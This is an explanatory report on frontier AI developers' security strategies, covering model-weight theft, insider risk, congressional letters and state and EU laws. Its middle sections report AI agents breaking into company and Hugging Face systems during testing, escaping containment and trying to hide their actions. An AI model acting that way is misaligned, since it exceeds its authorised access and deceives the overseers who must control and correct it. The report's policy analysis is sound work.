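# Written security strategies of frontier AI developers: what they should contain and how governments ask for them

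## What a security strategy is and why governments want to read one

A security strategy is an AI developer's written account of what it protects, against whom, by what measures, and how anyone can tell that the measures work. It covers the developer's models and the knowledge behind them, which outsiders may try to steal or alter and which the firm's own staff or AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) may misuse. The firms that matter most are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the time. Senator Mark Warner made an early request for such an account on 26 April 2023, when he wrote to the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, Apple and Google, and asked first for an overview of each company's "security approach or strategy" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023).

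That request is simple but hard to answer well. A company could truthfully reply with a page about firewalls and staff training, and the senator would learn almost nothing. To judge a security measure, a reader needs to know what it protects and how strong an attacker it should stop, since a control that defeats an amateur may do nothing against an intelligence service. Yet much of the detail that would make the answer informative would also help a thief. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) accepted that firms hold much information that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", but argued that policymakers still need to understand how a firm's measures translate into actual security, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could do damage far beyond the firm. Warner's question also left each company to decide what needed protecting,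 and none of the other fifteen questions mentioned model weights, which are now the central concern.

Such requests have not become much easier with practice. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but Casar's office judged in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had met the standard of transparency the members had asked for.

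Governments keep asking for these strategies because they increasingly see the theft of a leading model as their problem too. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of these firms as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business judgement. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). At another House hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said the country is "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats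 Question Witnesses*).

Outsiders have little evidence against which to check these opinions. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* concedes that nobody can say exactly how well protected each company is. The threat can also be overstated. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed intrusion and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could acquire American AI secrets, but warned against making policy as if Chinese progress rested on theft alone. Officials also cannot assume that a firm will tell them about a theft. A hacker stole secrets from OpenAI in the same month as Warner's letter. The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which relays press reports, says that executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the public or the FBI.

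### Model weights, and why nobody can undo their theft

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers using enormous amounts of data until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run and alter the model. According to RAND, a thief would also need only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculations that use the weights), which the thief might work out from the weights themselves.

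The weights attract thieves because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND cited training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, costs less than half a cent, so the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Training costs have since risen, and AI Frontiers puts a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. In an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote that taking the weights is less like stealing a blueprint than like stealing the finished product (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

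A stolen copy also escapes the developer's safeguards. Normally the weights stay on servers the developer controls, so it can monitor customers' requests and the model's answers, and cut off anyone who abuses the model. It also trains the model to refuse certain requests. A thief who runs the model on other machines avoids the monitoring and can remove the refusals by further training, known as fine-tuning. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, explained this in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), and cited Llama, a Meta model that leaked in 2023, as a case where people learned how poorly such guardrails hold. The Llama leak is weak evidence about determined theft, since Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway, but it is better evidence of what happens after a model leaks.

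A developer also cannot recover stolen model weights. The theft leaves the original in place, and the thief can make further copies that work as well as the first. A firm can change a stolen password, and it can switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department had told Anthropic it needed a licence to give foreigners access, and the company disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. But a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's disk, and even if the police seized one copy, nobody could show that no others remained.

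If a stolen model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its developer has built a better one. Newer models therefore do much less to reduce the harm from a theft when the worry is misuse than when it is economic competition between countries. Nevo grants that the economic loss shrinks somewhat as newer models overtake the stolen one, though even then a theft might be worth years of progress.

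### What else there is to protect

Algorithmic insights are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, held in code, documents and people's heads. They are very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief a working model the same day, whereas a thief who steals an insight still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they build. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication would have known how to make any language model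 they trained much more useful.

Insights also leak differently from weights. Weights can run to terabytes, so a firm can hold them in a few places and watch for large transfers, but an important idea may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In October 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported on an alleged recording attempt that led researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can see. Readers therefore learn little about how a firm protects its insights from a strategy that describes only locked-down servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead make compartmentalisation central, which means dividing up information, people and systems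 so that few individuals know the whole.

An internal model is one that a developer holds or uses itself but has not released. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* notes that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before public release. AI Frontiers argues that stealing an internal model would let a rival catch up with the leader, whereas stealing a released one would leave it behind. Outsiders may not even know that an internal model exists. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks, in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), published a letter asking the Treasury Secretary how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful "undisclosed" models. A security strategy that covers only released models would not answer that question, even though the unreleased ones are the most valuable thing the firm has.

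Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies after that, but such a firm still has to protect its code, its insights and whatever it is training next. It also has to protect the model's integrity by making sure that nobody secretly alters it. Ordinary software has been altered this way in the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. As Nevo describes it, intruders got into the system that assembled the company's product, so that its programmers saw their own legitimate code while customers received a doctored version. About 18,000 organisations installed it. A model tampered with before release would spread in the same way, and users might not notice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese open-weight models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss.

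### Security and safety

Security means stopping people or agents from taking or altering the model, while safety concerns what the model does in use. Someone who talks a chatbot into writing malicious software has got past a safety measure without stealing the weights. If an engineer walks out with the weights on a drive, security has failed even if nothing is wrong with the model. Safety depends on security because a thief can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

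An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage, willingly or under pressure. In Nevo's example, fifty employees can read the weights, and the firm is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two in three. Real employees' choices are not independent, but the risk still grows with the number of people who have access, which is why officials ask for that number.

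AI agents now belong in that count. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, observes that they can improvise and operate with legitimate credentials, which makes them hard to catch with controls designed to keep outsiders out. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its own agents had broken into company systems during internal tests and had in some cases tried to hide what they were doing (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). The agents could read 956 stored secrets and also ran their own code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A security strategy has to cover such incidents whether they are called safety failures, because the models did things nobody wanted, or security failures, because something inside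 the network reached material it was not authorized to read. Grassley and Banks asked companies for two notification policies, one for foreign actors who take weights and one for a company's own model or agent that attempts exfiltration, which means copying protected material out of the systems meant to hold it.

### Four documents and their readers

A security strategy is a firm's own argument for what it has chosen to protect and how. The firm has to give reasons that an outsider can follow. Officials and journalists easily confuse the strategy with three other documents.

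A system security plan is narrower and more detailed. An organisation under a security regime, such as a defence contractor, uses it to list its systems, the controls that the regime requires and how it meets each one. An inspector can check the plan line by line, but the organisation didn't draw up the list of controls, and the plan need not explain whether they suit the threat. RAND has studied seven US compliance regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, for lessons that might apply to AI. It cautions that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms.

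A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. It ties capability thresholds to safeguards, so that more dangerous capabilities trigger stronger precautions. Security is one part of the framework.

When a firm answers an official's questions, the official sets the agenda and the deadline. In September 2026, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate queries after the Hugging Face breach (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). A firm with a good strategy can draw on it for such replies. Otherwise it has to compose its position each time, and its answers may not agree.

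Legislators read these documents to decide whether they need to pass a law, so they want to know how strong an attacker the firm could withstand today and where it would need the government's help. Regulators need statements specific enough to check, including which systems they cover and when they take effect. Customers who build on a model want to know whether someone could tamper with it and whether they would hear about a breach. Investors want to know how much of the company's value a competitor could gain from a single theft.

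The public mostly wants to know whether firms keep their word. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into whether companies follow even their own commitments to security and safety. The groups were campaigning for binding rules and worded their claim strongly, but a reader who has only a company's assurances cannot easily disprove them.

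A firm writes its security strategy in sequence because each part depends on earlier ones. It first states its assets, the attackers it has in mind and the level of protection it is aiming for, because nobody can judge a safeguard without knowing these. It then describes the safeguards for systems, staff and AI agents, followed by its plan for detecting, handling and reporting incidents, which assumes that some safeguard will fail. After that, it sets out its assurance, which is the evidence from tests, audits or inspections that the measures exist and work. Once the full text is written, the firm decides which parts to publish.

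## Letters and invitations: what officials have asked without legal force

A member of Congress can send any company a list of questions with a deadline, and the company is free to ignore them. Several American lawmakers have asked about AI security this way since 2023, and the British government has made a similar request. The questions have become much more specific since then. The replies, and lawmakers' complaints about them, show which parts of their security companies tend to describe in little detail.

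### The first requests, in 2023

Senator Mark Warner sent letters to AI companies on 26 April 2023 and gave them a month to answer. The text his office released treats AI mainly as a product that other businesses would build on. Warner asked how each company limited outsiders' access to its model, watched for misuse, and guarded against prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text that a model reads. He also asked whether the company took part in testing and whether customers got accurate documentation. On breaches, he asked how the company looked for them, whether it had a response plan, how it had handled past incidents, and how it would warn users who had built the model into their own systems. Other questions covered technical standards, privacy and bias.

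The eighth question, on preventing unauthorised access to a company's systems and models, was the most relevant to model weights. The senator did not ask for a number in any of the sixteen questions, and so would have struggled to compare the companies' answers.

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. It also issued a guide, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, describing practices those policies might cover. One of the guide's nine headings was security controls, including the securing of model weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published responses. Because the responses were public and the companies had worked from the same list of topics, anyone could compare them. But publication gave the companies a reason to keep the security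 passages general, and the government could not make them say more.

Congress turned to model weights later, and by May 2025 the House Judiciary Committee was studying how to stop the theft of AI data, including the weights. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Nicholas Andersen, a former Trump administration cyber official, told the committee it might be time to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure.

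### Nine companies and the people who can reach their weights

On 29 April 2026 Senators Grassley and Banks sent letters with the same nine questions to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks published the standard text with a deadline of 26 May, but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gives the deadline as 20 May.

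Most of the nine questions concern personnel. The senators asked how each company vets staff, detects insider threats and monitors those with privileged access. They asked how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to the weights or to "weight-adjacent assets", and how that number has changed over the years. They wanted the same figures for Chinese nationals, and a list of any roles the company closes to them. Two further questions covered the notification policies for theft by foreign actors and for exfiltration by the company's own models.

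These questions would be harder for a company to evade than Warner's. The senators asked whether the company believes it can "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese threat actors now and, if not, what it would need to do so. A company that says yes will be embarrassed by a later theft, while one that says no admits a weakness but has an opening to ask for help. The senators also asked any company without a notification policy to say so and explain why, so it couldn't leave them to assume it had one.

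The headcount is inexact because the senators did not define weight-adjacent assets, and "indirect" access might include an administrator who can reset an engineer's password, or a cloud provider's technicians. Two companies with identical practices could therefore report very different totals. A careful company would state whom it counted and separate people who can run a model from those who can copy its weights. Otherwise a fall in the number might reflect a new definition rather than a change in security.

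The senators also asked which insider-threat weaknesses companies have in common and what government support would help. Companies have a reason to answer both questions fully, since the answers may bring them support they want.

### The letters after the agent intrusions

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, lawmakers' attention moved from thieves to the models themselves. The first request came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, listed no questions and set no deadline. In a briefing, a company can discuss matters it would not put on paper, but the public gets no text to check afterwards.

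Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 5 August about models that companies had not released. He pointed out that officials can rely on testing most products before they go on sale, whereas these models had caused trouble while still inside the companies. He asked how hard the models' weights would be to steal, what information about the models matters most for national security, how developers plan to contain them, and how a "FINRA for AI" would deal with them. FINRA is the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days. To answer properly, the Treasury would have had to ask the companies, since it could hardly say how well a company guards a model that it has told nobody about.

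On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Representative Casar sent OpenAI 23 questions, which contained another 33 lettered sub-questions, and gave it two weeks to reply. They also asked it to publish its logs, the automatic records of what the agents had done. Most of the questions in the letter, which the Office of Representative Casar (2026) published, concern the course of the Hugging Face incident, but several could be put to any developer:

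- How many times in the past year did an internal model act outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events did the company disclose?
- Which systems, if an internal model compromised them, would let it influence the training or safety testing of a later model?
- What rules decide when staff must take an incident to the company's leaders and report it to victims, law enforcement and governments?
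- What does the company still not know?

Representative Casar sent Anthropic a similar letter about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026).

Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI a week later, but neither released its logs. OpenAI said that it was building an automated shutdown capability (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). On other matters, it referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and a review by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. On 2 September Casar told both companies that their responses were insufficient and asked for full answers by 15 September.

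A week later, on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a letter with seven questions and asked for answers by 24 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment. He also asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything from METR and Redwood, when the safety and security committee that advises its board learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

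Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in the same week. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he sent OpenAI 16 questions, asked for a wide range of documents and set a deadline of 1 October. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported that he wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its own report on the incident. A company may redact a passage because it describes an unfixed vulnerability or because it is embarrassing, and readers can't tell which unless the company gives a reason for each redaction.

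Senator Chris Van Hollen separately called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. ABC News quoted one emailed statement responding to both senators, in which the company said it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report. The statement was for the press, and OpenAI may have responded further, but the statement addressed neither Hawley's demand for documents nor Van Hollen's call to share information with the agencies.

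In late September, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, asking for data on all known attempts by hostile actors to obtain model weights illegally and for details of current defences. This account comes from *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a short report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. A company can list only the attempts it noticed, so the one with the poorest monitoring might report the fewest. To interpret a low figure, Khanna would also need to know how each company looks for intruders and how often it detects the testers it hires to break in.

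### How the questions changed

Five of these requests compare as follows.

| Request and deadline | Model weights | Access | Incidents and AI agents | Whom the company tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner to AI companies, 26 April 2023; due 26 May | Not named | Limits on third parties' use of the model | How the company handled past incidents; nothing on agents | Users who have built on the model |
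| Grassley and Banks to nine companies, 29 April 2026; due 26 May | Whether the company can secure them against Chinese threat actors | How many people have it, how many are Chinese nationals, and how the numbers have changed | Nothing on past incidents; what the company would do if a model or agent attempted exfiltration | The US government |
| Banks to the Treasury, 5 August 2026; briefing within 60 days | How hard it would be for China to steal those of undisclosed models | Nothing | How developers plan to contain their systems | Nothing on company policies; which information matters most to the government |
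| House Democrats to OpenAI, 10 August 2026; due 24 August | Not named | What tools, credentials and network access the models had | Timeline, logs and a year's count of unauthorised actions | Leaders, affected parties, law enforcement, other developers and governments |
| Blumenthal to OpenAI, 9 September 2026; due 24 September | Not named | What outside investigators could see | Every escape, and every website the agents used to coordinate | The board's safety committee; why the company did not disclose earlier incidents |

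In 2023 Warner asked companies to describe their security practices. By 2026 lawmakers wanted counts, dates and policies, and sometimes the underlying records. They also expected companies to tell them about security problems, whereas Warner had asked only how a company would alert the users who depended on its model.

The 2026 requests fall into two groups with little overlap. Grassley, Banks and Khanna were concerned about someone taking the weights. The House Democrats and Blumenthal, writing after the intrusions, were concerned about what the models had done and did not mention weights. Only Grassley and Banks asked about both dangers together, in their question about a company's own model or agent, three months before OpenAI's disclosure. A company that bases its security strategy on the most recent letter will probably leave out half of what the next one asks.

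Warner had asked which outside security standards each company followed. That question does not appear in any of the later lists in the table. The House Democrats instead asked OpenAI at what level it had classified the models under its own safety framework, on what date, and who had made the decision. A company that publishes a policy should therefore expect legislators to ask for proof that the company followed it.

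None of the five lists includes a request for a company to name the strongest attacker it could stop. Grassley and Banks came closest, but they asked only about China, and a company might answer differently for a criminal gang or a disgruntled engineer.

### Asking about nationality

The questions about Chinese nationals are the most contentious in any of the letters. Grassley and Banks based them on three pieces of evidence. Earlier in 2026, a jury had convicted a Chinese national, a former Google employee, of stealing information about the company's AI work. An indictment in the case described programmes sponsored by the Chinese state that offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space in exchange for passing on what they know. The senators also cited an April 2025 report which said that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter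 of policy, and that those with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure.

That last point is the best argument for the questions, since it doesn't assume that anyone is disloyal. An engineer whose parents live in China may face a threat that a colleague from Ohio never will, and an employer who refuses to consider this cannot help the engineer resist it. The conviction is weaker support because it shows only that such theft happens, not how often it happens or how Chinese nationals compare with other employees.

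Discrimination law is the first difficulty. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law separately protects some non-citizens, such as refugees and many permanent residents, from rejection because of their citizenship status. There are exceptions, such as for jobs that require a security clearance, and export rules may require a company to get a licence before showing certain technology to a foreign employee. Counting the Chinese nationals on staff breaks none of these laws, but the senators also asked which roles they "are not permitted to hold". A company that answered with a list of restrictions it had chosen itself might give an employee evidence for a lawsuit. If a company does restrict a role, it should be able to say which law or contract requires the restriction.

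The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Researchers who expect suspicion at an American company may take a job elsewhere, and some may take what they have learned to China. The programmes in the indictment would then find it easier to recruit them. But a headcount does not itself exclude anyone, and the damage would depend on how companies and Congress used the figures. At a small company, publishing a count of two or three people with access to the weights could also help a foreign intelligence service work out whom to approach.

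The strongest reason to doubt the questions is that nationality is a poor measure of the danger the senators described. The report they cited warned about ethnic Chinese people and about family and financial ties. A count by nationality would leave out an American citizen with parents in Shanghai but include a Chinese citizen whose close relatives have all emigrated, even though Beijing may have little hold on that person.

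In an invented example, 500 people can reach a company's weights, and 50 of them are Chinese nationals. The example assumes, generously to the senators' case, that a Chinese national is ten times as likely as anyone else to steal the weights (one in 1,000 compared with one in 10,000). The expected number of thieves is then 0.05 among the 50 and 0.045 among the other 450. Removing every Chinese national would leave nearly half the risk in place, and 999 of every 1,000 people removed would have done nothing wrong. Cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 100, in the same proportions, would remove four-fifths of the risk without considering nationality.

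The senators' question about total access is therefore more useful than the one about Chinese nationals. A company can still address foreign pressure by asking everyone with privileged access about ties to hostile states and giving them a safe way to report any approach from one. If it prefers not to give the nationality figures, it should say so and explain what it does instead, because readers will otherwise suspect that it has never looked into the issue.

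### How a vague answer shows itself

In his letters of 2 September, Casar set out what the members had asked and what each company left out, so the letters also serve as a guide to evasive answers. Casar is not a neutral judge. ABC News reported a week later that he would sponsor a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. But his office linked to both companies' replies when it published the complaints, so readers can check the criticism against them.

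Vagueness is easiest to spot when a question asks for a number and the answer gives a description. The members asked OpenAI how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing. According to the follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and June in a footnote but did not say how many there were.

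Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,006 runs, and it reported three incidents. In its follow-up to the company, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) objected that Anthropic had not said which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Without that information, the total is not very reassuring, because there could be other incidents in runs that nobody reviewed.

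Anthropic also assured the members that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented" what happened. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. To support such an assurance, a company needs to repeat the tasks with the safeguards switched on and report how often the model still misbehaves. OpenAI had published something closer to that, reporting that its production safeguards made models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure (The Next Web, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Readers may doubt the figure, but they can at least ask how OpenAI measured it.

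References to other documents also need checking, since they may not lead to the fact in question. The House Democrats asked for the instructions and scoring rules that OpenAI gave its models in the test. Casar wrote that both reports on the incident describe these but do not reproduce them. The members also asked about press reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, and Casar found no OpenAI document that confirmed or denied them.

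Some of the gaps are excusable. The members asked both companies to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no security team could honestly do. Logs may contain working methods of attack, and two weeks is a short time to answer 23 questions. But according to Casar, both companies said nothing about the guarantee. They could have refused it openly and explained which risks remained, and they could have offered to show the logs to congressional staff in private. When a company leaves something out without explanation, readers can't tell whether it is protecting a secret or hiding a failure.

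Detailed answers lead to harder questions. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's published timeline had largely settled what happened, so investigators could now ask why testing restarted on 8 July and who authorised it. A company's lawyers might see such questions as a reason to publish less, but for legislators this is how the exchange should work.

### What a letter can compel

None of these letters obliged a company to reply. Congressional committees and subcommittees can issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to produce documents or testify, but the majority party normally controls that power. The House Democrats were in the minority, so Casar, Ramirez and colleagues urged the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. Only Johnson could arrange them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress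 sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Hawley was closer to having subpoena power because he chaired a subcommittee, but The Next Web noted that his letter was still not a subpoena, and that congressional letters often produce documents that answer nothing.

Alabama went further and served OpenAI with a subpoena for all documents related to the hack, details of every employee involved in training the model, and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand, all due by 14 September, Gizmodo (2026) reported. The House Democrats had also asked whether anyone had warned the company, but they could not compel an answer. Some letters have legal consequences without compelling disclosure. In early August, 15 state attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve all materials about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A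 company that deletes records after such a notice can expect a court to hold the deletion against it.

Companies often cooperate anyway. The people who write these letters also write laws, and OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules in the same week that Hawley began investigating it. Lawmakers can learn a lot from willing companies. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, briefed House investigators on their use of Chinese models, and that two committee chairmen then published a 50-page report criticising the practice. That criticism may make other companies less willing to cooperate.

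Knowingly giving false information to a congressional committee's investigation can be a federal crime, but leaving a question unanswered in a voluntary reply is not. Companies with something to hide will therefore tend to skip an awkward question rather than answer it falsely. When judging a reply, it helps to check it against the original letter for unanswered questions.

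## What laws and executive orders require in writing

Laws in the United States and the European Union require some developers to answer some of the questions in lawmakers' letters, and developers that don't answer can be fined. The laws differ in which developers they cover and who can read the answers. Most let the developer decide how strong its security should be.

### The federal reporting duty that ended in 2025

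President Joe Biden issued the first binding American demand when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. It covered companies developing, or intending to develop, highly capable general models that could threaten national security. Until the Commerce Department defined such models, the main test was whether training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetical steps.

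These companies had to tell the government how they protected the training process from tampering by "sophisticated threats". They also had to report who owned and held the weights, and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". The order set no standard for these measures and did not cover algorithmic insights.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau about any training run above the threshold that it was carrying out or planned to carry out within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including some about security, and given the company 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Because the answers would have gone only to the government, a company could have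 described its security weaknesses without revealing them to potential thieves. Wilful refusal could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Commerce Department never completed its rule. Fifteen months later, Senators Grassley and Banks had to send letters to nine companies asking whether they could secure their weights.

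### California's published framework

California became the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main writing requirement applies to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. BillTrack50's summary gives the same revenue figure.

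Such a developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on its website, according to the bill's official digest (reproduced by Plural Policy). The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

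That clause covers tampering as well as theft, and it includes internal parties, so a framework that described only firewalls would fall short. The clause does not cover algorithmic insights, and it does not define "unreleased." A developer might apply the word only to models it has not launched, but the safer reading also includes models it sells access to on its own servers, because those weights have not been released either and a thief would want them just as much.

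A larger weakness is that SB 53 sets no level of security. One developer could write that it protects its weights with encryption and access controls, and another that it could stop a well-funded criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. Both would have described their practices, but only the second would have helped readers judge them. The law may even favour the first developer, because it penalises companies for failing to follow their own frameworks, and a vague promise is hard to break. Developers must also describe how they draw on national and international standards, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. These two provisions discourage vagueness, though perhaps not strongly enough.

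The developer must publish the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of how it assesses catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the sources of such risk. The summaries need not describe security practices, but a developer worried about its own agents breaking out would have to discuss that risk in them if the result could be catastrophic. Only the state attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

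### New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Summaries from 2025 therefore describe an earlier version of the law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to comply with it.

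New York's original RAISE Act bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. The amendments replaced much of its text with text from California's law and adopted that law's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also replaced the cost threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

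New York will require large developers to publish a framework that covers their cybersecurity practices, as California does, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A framework written for California should therefore need few changes, although New York has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

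The two states could still diverge, because New York has assigned its law to a financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under the Act and has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department already requires banks and insurers to adopt written cybersecurity policies and report each year whether they have complied. If it treats AI developers the same way, New York may specify details that California leaves to the companies.

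### Whether federal law will override the states

In December 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Neither step cancels a state law, so California's law stands until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. A developer that stopped updating its framework in the meantime would risk penalties.

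In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service cited two federal proposals as examples. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, then only a discussion draft, would outline transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. The draft is more relevant to security strategies, but testing a model for flaws does not show how well the developer protects its weights. If Congress overrides the state laws without requiring developers to explain how well they protect their weights, it will remove the only American requirements to publish that explanation.

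### The European duty and its Code of Practice

SB 53 requires developers to describe their security, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk in models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. Its preamble refers to theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases, and lists algorithms as well as weights among the things to secure. This covers at least part of what the American state laws omit.

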